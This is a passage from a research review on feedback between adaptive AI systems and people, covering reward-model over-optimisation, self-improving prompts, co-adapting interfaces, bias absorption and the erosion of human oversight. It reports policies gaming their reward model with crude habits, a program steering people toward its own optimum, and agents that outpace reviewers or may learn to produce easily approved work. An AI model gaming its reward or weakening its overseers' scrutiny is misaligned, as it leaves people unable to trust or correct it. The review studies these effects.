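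Baldo and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the other, the policy wrote short stories. The researchers estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for stories (0 to 100). Each run lasted 200 steps.

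| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Average reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The runs without penalties again show the over-optimisation curve, in which reward-model scores rise while answers get worse. Dynalize's final score was higher than the best score those runs reached, so it helped more than stopping them early would have. Its benchmark scores still fell from their peak, by 0.12 and 1.6 points compared with 0.32 and 4.1 in the runs without penalties, which suggests that it slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

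Some of the policy's habits were crude. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The story prompts came from an internet forum, and the share of reasoning traces that named it rose from 1% to 59%.

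Dynalize corrects the policy's drift towards habits that the reward model overrates, but only after they appear. Under Dynalize, "Okay" became just as common at first and declined only once a penalty covered it. The proposer's instructions already named inflated length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical faults, and the penalties it wrote included all three. About half of the late-training gain on MindEval came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates whether replies are natural and free of repeated phrases. The gain in clinical accuracy was much smaller, at 0.19 points.

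If the reward model, the proposer and the judge all favoured the same fault, the proposer would not write a penalty for it, and the two sides here could agree on a wrong standard. The main benchmark might also miss the fault, because the model that proposed the penalties also played the patients and graded the conversations. When two other models graded the same conversations, they found advantages at least as large. A quirk of one model is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a preference common to language models could still explain part of it. The benchmark scores included no ratings from people.

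Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers to its original 30,000. Each new pair matched an answer that triggered no penalties with one that did. The policy still found ways to exploit the new reward model, mostly different from the earlier ones. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), which illustrates Liu and colleagues' warning that such accuracy may be a poor predictor of how a reward model performs in training.

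The preferred answer in each new pair had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model. The new reward model therefore probably inherited many of the original's other biases, and the experiment did not test the effect of fresh human labels. In a further experiment, the policy held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The reward model's input then showed the policy repeating itself, but the benchmark score still rose and fell as before.

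### Steering or selecting

A supervisor can also intervene in the optimisation without changing the score. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital compared two ways of doing this in Pythia, a system that improves its own instructions. Starting with only each symptom's name, Pythia looked for three symptoms in patients' notes.

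A language model reads each note and decides whether a given symptom is present. The same model, in other roles, explains the errors and rewrites the instructions. Each rewrite tries to reduce either missed cases or false alarms, depending on which rate is too high. Stricter instructions reduce false alarms but make the model miss more cases, and looser ones do the reverse. For brain fog after Covid, which appeared in only 3% of notes, the system swung between finding every case and finding none. Even at its worst, it was at least 95% accurate because almost all the notes were negative.

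Cagan and colleagues then tried two supervisors. A guiding agent told the system to try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. A selector agent let all seven rounds finish, then chose the instructions that had done best on the 200 notes used for development. The table gives F1 scores on 200 other notes. F1 is 1 if the system finds every case with no false alarms and 0 if it finds none.

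| Symptom | Share of notes | First round | Seventh round | Guiding agent | Selector agent | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With the guiding agent, the system's scores fluctuated less on the development notes and it reached its highest brain fog score there, 0.47, but it found no cases in the other notes. Cagan and colleagues suggest that active guidance gives the system more ways to overfit to the development notes, whereas the selector chooses among instructions written without knowledge of its criterion. But those instructions are not entirely independent of the criterion, because Pythia already discards rewrites that lower F1 on the development notes, and the selector uses the same measure.

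In the hospital's own summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the selector chose the first round for all three symptoms. It prevented failure by rejecting every later change, so stopping after one round would have worked equally well. It also missed the much better second round for brain fog. At 3% prevalence, the development notes contained only about six cases, so finding or missing one could change which round looked best. The summary concludes that one should let a chaotic process run and then pick the best outcome, which is broader than these results support.

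## How do people and adaptive machines change each other?

People also adapt to the machines they use, although the training methods described so far mostly treat human judgement as a fixed standard. This adaptation is easiest to measure in laboratory games, where researchers can specify each side's goal exactly.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three such experiments online, each with 20 people. Each participant moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's position, h, and on a second number, m, which a program controlled and the participant couldn't see. The participant's cost, which determined the height of the bar, was

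c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

The program had a different cost to minimise:

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

These goals conflict only partly, mainly over m. The program's cost function is lowest when h and m are both 0, while the participant's is lowest when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7.

### Two outcomes of the same game

If m is fixed, the participant's best choice is h = m/3 − 2/15, where the slope of c_H with respect to h is zero. If h is fixed, the program's best choice is m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, so this point is the Nash equilibrium.

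The outcome changes if the program follows the participant instantly. Then m always equals h, and moving the mouse changes both numbers. Substituting m = h into the participant's cost gives

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is lowest at h = 0.2. The point (0.2, 0.2) is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, chooses while taking into account how the other, the follower, will respond. Here the participant leads. The participant's cost is 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium but only 0.080 at this one, while the program's cost is 0.02 at both.

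In the first experiment, the program adjusted m by gradient descent at one of seven speeds, α:

m ← m − α(m − h)

At the slowest speed, α was 0 and m stayed at −0.2. At the fastest, α was 1 and m copied h at every update. As the program got faster, participants' typical positions shifted from near the Nash equilibrium to near the Stackelberg one. The results differed significantly only from the Stackelberg prediction at the slowest speed, and only from the Nash prediction at the fastest.

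Participants watched the bar, whose height already included the program's response, so anyone who looked for the shortest bar was searching along the line m = h. This gave them the advantage of leading without their having to know that the program was following. If they had instead taken gradient steps like the program, treating m as fixed, changing the program's speed could not have moved the point where both gradients are zero.

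At both ends of the range, the program follows a fixed rule (m = −0.2 or m = h), so the clearest results of this experiment show only the people adapting. In the other two experiments, the rule itself adapted.

### When the program adapts its rule

Both of these experiments had ten pairs of 20-second trials, and the program started with the rule m = h. In the second experiment, the program added a constant to its rule in one trial of each pair and measured how far the participant moved for each unit that m changed. It then set the slope of its rule to the value that would give the program the best result if the participant kept responding at that rate.

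In theory, this process settles at a slope of about 1.35, with h near 0.28 and m near 0.37. At that point the participant's cost has fallen from 0.080 to 0.060, but the program's has risen from 0.020 to 0.043. The program does worse because its calculation omits how its own slope affects the participant's response. In the experiment, the slopes moved significantly in the predicted direction, but the shift in people's actions wasn't statistically significant.

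The third experiment used a simpler method that worked better for the program. It tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own costs and adjusted the slope in the direction that lowered them. The rule was always m = Lh, which passes through the program's preferred point. Under this rule, the participant's cost contains the term

(2/15 − 22L/75)h

If L is 5/11, this term disappears, leaving a constant plus a positive multiple of h². The participant's best position is therefore 0, which makes m 0 too. Moving right from 0 directly harms the participant but also increases m, which benefits them. The benefit outweighs the harm when L is 1, but the two cancel when L is 5/11, so the participant has no reason to leave the point that is best for the program.

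By the last pair of trials, the program's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value, although its slope still differed from 5/11. Both can be true because the program's cost changes little near its optimum. At a slope of 0.6, for example, a participant who chose perfectly would settle at about 0.056, and the program's cost would already have fallen by 91%, from 0.020 to about 0.0018.

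Chasnov and colleagues describe this outcome as being at the human's expense, but whether it is depends on what the machine would otherwise have done. The participant's cost rises from 0.080 under the starting rule to 0.096, which is still well below the 0.144 of the Nash equilibrium. So a program that steers people can leave them better off than one that doesn't respond to them at all.

The program needed only its own costs and a record of the participant's movements; it didn't have to infer the participant's goal. A recommender that adjusts itself to increase watch time has similar information, but may not have similar control. These participants had one number to minimise, couldn't see the program's actions and had no reason to resist, and the session took less than 15 minutes.

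Twenty people is also a small sample for showing that behaviour matches a prediction, because a real difference between the two could easily fail to reach significance. The pattern did hold in variations with different starting rules, different program optima and non-quadratic cost functions. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person could also respond by reasoning about the program's rule, and the program could then reason about that, and so on indefinitely, but they did not observe this.

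### Encoders and decoders

In a brain-computer interface, the goals of the user and the software conflict much less, since both are supposed to make the cursor go where the user intends. The software, called the decoder, is half of the system. The other half is the user's way of turning an intention into neural activity, which researchers call the encoder. An encoder that works well with one decoder may work badly with another.

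Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, treat co-adaptation as a search for the best pair of encoder and decoder. They conclude that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation can't outperform the best fixed decoder once the user has fully learned to control it. This is because co-adaptation has to end at some pair, and no pair has a smaller error than the best one. If the user is given the best pair's decoder and it stays fixed, a user who learns optimally will find an encoder that matches that pair's error.

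A version with a single signal shows how this works. Suppose the user's intention varies with a variance of 1. The signal is a times the intention plus noise, also with a variance of 1, and the decoder multiplies the signal by f. The average squared error is

(fa − 1)² + f²

Suppose also that the user can't raise a above 2. Without a limit, the best solution would be an infinitely strong signal. With this limit, the best pair is a = 2 and f = 0.4, which gives an error of 0.2.

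If the designer fixes f at 0.8 instead, the user does best with a = 1.25, and the error is 0.64. Letting the decoder adapt corrects this bad choice of f. The decoder's best response to a = 1.25 is f of about 0.49, the user then raises a to 2, and the decoder moves f to 0.4. A decoder fixed at 0.4 from the start would have done just as well.

The pair a = −2 and f = −0.4 is equally good. But a user who has learned the first encoder and receives the second decoder will send the cursor the wrong way, with an error of 3.4, compared with 1 for a cursor that never moved. The two codes in the signalling game are incompatible in the same way. In simulations with up to 200 neural channels, Merel and colleagues also found that different random starts led to different pairs with the same error.

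People tested the approach in a simulator that imitates a brain-computer interface without an implant. They learned to control the precomputed decoders, which performed better, as predicted. This supports the claim that people can learn a well-chosen fixed decoder. Because the decoder did not adapt to its users, the experiment measures only how people adapt to machines.

### Why decoders adapt anyway

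To calculate the best decoder in advance, a designer has to know what the user is trying to minimise, how noisy the signals are and which patterns of neural activity the user can learn to produce. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the designer might lack some of this information or find the calculation too hard. They add that co-adaptation has the same problems, because a designer who doesn't know how the user learns can also tune an adaptive decoder badly.

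The signals also change. Wilson, Stein and colleagues explain in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that interfaces implanted in the brain need frequent recalibration because changes in neural activity build up over time. The best possible decoder in January may no longer be the best in March. The theorem compares pairs under fixed conditions, so it doesn't apply to a decoder that has to keep up with these changes.

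User learning can also be slow. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews experiments that altered a decoder after subjects had learned to use it. Subjects adapted within a day if their neurons could keep their usual patterns of correlation, but needed several days of training if the new decoder required different patterns. An adaptive decoder can give someone usable control sooner.

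Initial calibration is another weak point. Designers often fit a decoder to recordings of a person moving or imagining moving, but Dadarlat and colleagues note that better predictions on these recordings don't necessarily lead to better closed-loop control. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* and similar work on body-machine interfaces, which read body movements instead of neural signals, therefore treat decoder adaptation as a way to compensate for the mismatch. The paper also points out that many adaptation methods require an estimate of where the user is trying to move, which isn't always available.

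De Santis modelled an interface that converts many inputs from the body into a few outputs and adjusts itself to lose as little of the user's movement as possible. The simulated user repeats movements that have a larger effect on the device. Suppose a movement has a component of 3 in one direction and 4 in another, and the interface reads only the first. Then 9/25, or 36%, of the movement's power gets through. The user can raise this share by moving more in the first direction, and the interface can raise it by turning the direction it reads towards the one the user already favours.

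De Santis concludes from the simulations that co-adaptation is superior to user adaptation alone. This doesn't contradict Merel and colleagues, because their theorem is about the best fixed decoder and a user who learns perfectly. The simulated user learns a workable strategy that may not be optimal, and the interface has no knowledge of the task. Under those conditions, an adaptive interface can easily do better than a particular static one. The size of the advantage for real users depends on how closely they resemble the simulated one.

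### Matching the speed of two learners

An adaptive decoder can also move too fast for its user. If one of the two learners in the cursor example is a person who corrects 60% of each miss, a decoder that corrects the other 40% removes the error in one round. A decoder that corrects the whole miss would be ideal if the person did nothing, but together they overshoot by 60% of the miss every round. The best setting depends on how fast the person learns, which varies between users.

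Dadarlat and colleagues report that models of co-adaptation become unstable when the learning rates are mismatched. They also report that fully retraining the decoder every day disrupts learning, while occasional adaptation preserves the user's skill. This fits other evidence they review that subjects who had mastered a fixed mapping could recall it later, even after learning something else. If the mapping changes before the user has learned it, the user has no stable skill to recall.

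A University of Washington group has tried to reduce the trial and error in these choices, and published its paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes the experiment. Participants wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and contracted their muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. The decoder turned the muscle signals into cursor velocity and adapted as the participants practised. According to the preprint, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, 14 people took part.

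*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), the doctoral thesis of the paper's lead author, presents the theory behind it. The thesis models the user and the decoder as players in a potential game, in which small gradient steps can't cycle. Each player minimizes a combination of tracking error and a penalty on effort. In the experiments, the decoder's learning rate affected performance and could disrupt co-adaptation, but its starting point did not affect performance. Changing the decoder's effort penalty changed users' effort but not their performance.

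The single-signal model can show how that last result might arise. Leave out the noise and let both players minimise

(fa − 1)² + pa² + qf²

where p penalises the user's effort and q penalises the decoder's. If p and q are both 0.01, the pair settles with a and f both close to 1, and the cursor covers 99% of the intended distance. If q rises to 0.04, f falls to 0.7 and a rises to 1.4. The user's signal is now about 40% stronger, but the cursor still covers 98% of the distance. The user has compensated for a weaker decoder, and someone who looked only at the cursor would hardly notice.

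Gillam quotes Sam Burden, one of the senior authors, suggesting that a rehabilitation device could use this kind of influence to elicit muscle activity that people find hard to produce when instructed. As in the third bar game, the designer would change the machine's rule to change what the person finds it best to do. The two cases differ in whether the designer chose the goal for the user's benefit.

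In this experiment, the person and the decoder each respond to the other's changes. Waggoner criticised it for not being able to isolate what the user learned. The researchers estimated each user's encoder by fitting a straight line that relates muscle signals to the positions of the target and cursor. But when the decoder changes, the cursor ends up in different places, so the fitted line can change even if the user's behaviour hasn't.

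Suppose someone pushes in proportion to the cursor's error but can't push harder than 1 unit. When the errors are 1 unit to either side, the fitted slope is 1. If a worse decoder produces errors of 2 units, the slope drops to 0.5, and the user appears to have become half as responsive. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder that don't depend on the user's actions, to help separate the user's response from the effects of the loop. Predicting how the pair behaves may be enough for designing an interface, but not for explaining how people learn.

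### How people absorb a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants to study whether people pick up a machine's errors of judgement.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new sets of faces. It classified 65% of the new sets as more sad.

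The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. Only 63% of them were correct. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the same kind of network on other labels that also had a 3-point bias:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, slightly altered | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
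| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When trained on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time. The labels contained no information about the faces, so always giving the more common answer produced the highest accuracy, 53%. Answering at random in the same 53–47 split would have matched only about 50% of the labels. Because training rewarded accuracy on the labels, it led the network to exaggerate the bias. Majority voting in the self-play experiments amplified common answers in a similar way.

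A new group of 50 people then did the task alongside the biased network. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer, rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so they had learned the bias instead of just deferring to the network.

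Other groups worked with human partners, or with a partner that the researchers had described incorrectly. The human partners, who had first studied other people's answers, chose "more sad" 55% of the time.

| Real partner | Described as | Answers changed after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 17% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% |
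| People | Person | 11% | No significant rise |

The label strongly affected whether people changed their answers. When they believed an AI had disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, whether or not the disagreement really came from an AI. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the actual source, and was by far the largest when people knew they were working with the network.

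The network's bias was about three times as large as the human partners', and its answers came from one consistent source instead of 50 different people, so these results don't show that people absorb more bias from an AI than from an equally biased person. The experiment reasonably compares typical partners of each kind, but the difference would probably shrink if the human partners were as biased as the network.

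In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Glickman and Sharot paired them with simple programs they had written to be accurate, biased or noisy. The biased program overestimated by about 25 points, and people who worked only with it developed a bias of about 5 points. People who worked only with the accurate one reduced their average error by 3.6 points. Again, people gave each estimate before seeing the program's, so they can't have been copying it.

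An accurate machine can therefore improve a person's own judgement. But participants always had to make an attempt first, so the result may not apply to professionals who let an accurate system do the work and lose practice. Participants also reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally large.

The third task used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photos of a financial manager. Participants saw sets of six faces, one from each of six combinations of race and gender, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before viewing some of the generated images and 38% immediately afterwards. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot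 didn't measure how long the effect lasted, and it could fade quickly.

### Would the bias keep growing?

Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, but they measured its two halves separately. One group of people influenced the network, which then influenced a different group, but nobody retrained it on the second group's answers. In the other two tasks, the machine did not change at all. In the bar games with an adapting rule and the muscle interface, people and machines do influence each other, but only over a single task with a clear measure of success.

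In the faces task, the network multiplied the bias in its training data by about five, from 3.1 points to 15.3. The people who worked with it ended up with about three quarters of its bias, or 11.4 points. If the loop continued and both ratios stayed the same, each full round would multiply the bias by about 3.7, until it approached the maximum of 50 points.

With more accurate labels, the same calculation shows the bias shrinking. The network trained on nearly correct answers passed on a 3-point bias without amplifying it. If people then absorbed three quarters of that, the bias would be 2.2 points after one round and would keep shrinking, because the gains around the loop now multiply to less than one, as in the small gain theorem. This suggests that the accuracy of people's judgements matters as much as the size of their bias, since noisy answers led the network to amplify the bias.

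The ratios probably wouldn't stay the same. The first group's bias fell from 57% "more sad" answers in the first block to 52% in the rest, before any machine was involved, so people may correct some errors with practice. But someone who trusts the network may stop noticing those errors. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to retrain the network on the answers of people it had influenced, return it to them, repeat this for several rounds, and compare the results with those of a group whose network never changed.

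## Does human oversight hold up when the overseer adapts as well?

Hospitals, courts and software companies rely on overseers, people who monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. Overseers also learn from the system they watch. If it is nearly always right, they may check it less carefully and stop noticing the errors they are supposed to catch.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses any risk, decides whether to intervene, and carries out that decision. An intervention changes what the system does, which changes what the overseer sees next. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it could harm the patient, decides to override it, and corrects the report.

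### Delays and weak links

The loop can fail at any step. The overseer needs to receive the relevant information in time, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and a workable way to act on it. Suppose an overseer performs each of four steps (monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening) correctly 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The overseer then stops about 81% of errors (0.95⁴). If one of the steps works only half the time, the figure drops to about 43%.

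Some failures are almost impossible to detect from a single case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient's alert at a time, so they could not judge the system's overall accuracy.

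Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or safety officers look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer to enforce legal and contractual duties. Looking for patterns takes time, though. If a hospital processes 200 scans a day and its safety officer reviews the figures monthly, a new fault that affects 1% of scans can affect 60 of them before the officer sees it.

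Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

### How a better system can let more errors through

An overseer who becomes less vigilant can cancel out a system's improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that a system errs in 5% of cases and its overseer catches 80% of the errors, so errors get through in 1% of cases. Developers then reduce the error rate to 2%. Because errors are now rare, the overseer pays less attention and catches only 40% of them. Errors then get through in 1.2% of cases, slightly more than before.

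If c is the new catch rate, the improvement makes no difference when

2% × (1 − c) = 1%

which gives c = 50%. Above 50%, fewer errors get through than before, and below 50%, more do. If the system's error rate fell below 1%, the combined result would be better than at the start even if the overseer caught nothing.

Any danger is therefore greatest partway through the improvement. Suppose the catch rate is always 16 times the error rate, so the overseer again catches 80% of errors when the system errs in 5% of cases. As the system improves, the share of cases with an uncaught error rises from 1% to a peak of about 1.6%, when the system's error rate is 3.1%. It returns to 1% only when the system's error rate has fallen to 1.25%. If the catch rate fell more slowly, there might be no peak.

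An overseer can catch a smaller share of errors without having become less vigilant, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose the original system makes four obvious errors and one subtle one in every 100 cases, and the overseer catches only the obvious ones. If developers remove three of the obvious errors, the catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, though the overseer hasn't changed. One error in every 100 cases still gets through, because the developers removed only errors that the overseer was already catching.

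### What happens when the AI is wrong

Overseers often miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

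An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median reader detected 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when working alone, but 39% when working with the AI. The effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

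These experiments show that people follow wrong advice, but they don't show that people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Both mammography studies used a much higher error rate than a deployed system would probably have. A direct test would vary the error rate while keeping the errors equally hard to spot. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods, so a decline in the share of errors caught is plausible, but its size is unknown.

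People can also rely on an AI too much and still do better with it overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each mammogram. AI support also reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the increase in detections did not come with an increase in missed cancers. The trial did not test whether the readers became worse at reading mammograms without the AI.

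### Do doctors lose skill?

Most evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for polyps (growths on the bowel wall), especially adenomas, the kind that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

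*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It found no significant change in their unassisted performance between the first phase and the last.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 7 with 100–1,000 and 6 with over 1,000 |
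| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| Design | Retrospective, before and after introduction | Prospective, before, during and after use |
| AI in the final period | Still in use for other colonoscopies | Removed |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unassisted rate, first and last period | 28.4%, 22.4% | Less experienced: 31.9%, 36.3%. Experienced: 28.3%, 27.2% |

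The Polish result could have causes other than lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so doctors may have been busier (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. It is also unclear whether the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period were chosen at random.

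The change in the patients' sex ratio can't explain the drop. Adenomas are more common in men, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection. Adjusting for patient differences therefore makes the estimated decline slightly larger.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a decline similar in size to the Polish drop. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24% decrease to a 12% increase. A 24% decrease in the odds would lower the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss.

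This is a particular concern for the less experienced doctors, who would normally improve with practice. The apparent rise in their detection rate, from 31.9% to 36.3%, also partly reflects who performed the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the final phase, and their detection rates were relatively low. If each doctor counts equally, the average instead falls slightly, from 31.8% to 30.1%. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that using AI made these doctors better or worse at working without it.

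Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference in timing could explain the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some procedures while doing others without it, so they may have become used to waiting for the AI's prompts. If so, the effect might fade once the AI is removed entirely. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, which is a possible mechanism.

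The choice of outcome may matter too. The Norwegian measure counts only polyps of at least 5 mm, a size doctors estimate by eye. If AI mainly makes doctors less attentive to very small growths, the effect would not show up in the Norwegian trial. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). This is consistent with a loss confined to less serious growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for it to be strong evidence.

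The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on their AI less because it helped only some of them. It raised detection among the less experienced doctors to 39.5% while they used it, but the experienced doctors did no better with it.

The Polish study therefore suggests that doctors' unassisted performance may fall while they are using AI. Together, the two studies don't establish that the loss is real, or that it would last. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then regularly measure how both groups perform without it.

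### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to make overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this. Participants read witness statements about a crime and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI, which contradicted the statements in a third of cases. Some participants gave their own judgement first, and others saw the AI's assessment first.

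In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, and the share who were right fell to 43% (from 49 to 32 of 74 people). At the same step, 34% of the other group were right, which was not a statistically significant difference from the first group.

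The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, in which the evidence was clearer. Again, people's own judgements were more accurate if they hadn't yet seen the AI's mistakes. But 21% of those who judged first went along with at least one of the three mistakes, compared with 24% of the others. When confirming or changing the AI's assessment, 31% of those who judged first were right about all three, compared with 30% of the others. Neither difference was significant.

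In both experiments, most people did not accept the AI's answer. In the first, only 25 of 150 did, but many of the others still answered incorrectly. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high, so someone torn between the evidence and the AI's answer could choose medium, which counted as wrong. The AI's mistake could therefore lead people to a wrong answer even when they didn't agree with the AI.

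Earlier studies found more benefit in having people decide before they see an AI's suggestion. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who decided before seeing an AI's wrong suggestion performed better and were less likely to follow it. Green and Chen found that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's assessment and another afterwards. The benefit may therefore depend on the task and on how people give their final answer.

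Even if recording a judgement first doesn't protect the final decision, it preserves an opinion that the AI has not influenced, which someone else can compare with the AI's. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the AI give the second opinion and having an independent person or committee resolve disagreements.

None of these experiments shows what happens after months of routine use. Agudo and colleagues modelled theirs on RisCanvi, a tool that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Experience might have made the officials less critical, but they also differ from the experiment's participants in their training, incentives and workload.

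### Overseeing agents

AI agents are harder to oversee than systems that give one answer at a time, because they carry out many steps on their own. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. An agent can produce plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can review them. It also asks for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and approve requests without paying much attention.

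The argument builds on an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but still has to take over in the rare, difficult cases that the machine can't handle.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but leave gaps that an overseer might not notice. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a potential feedback loop, which they have not measured, in which training agents on careless approvals could teach them to produce work that is easy to approve.

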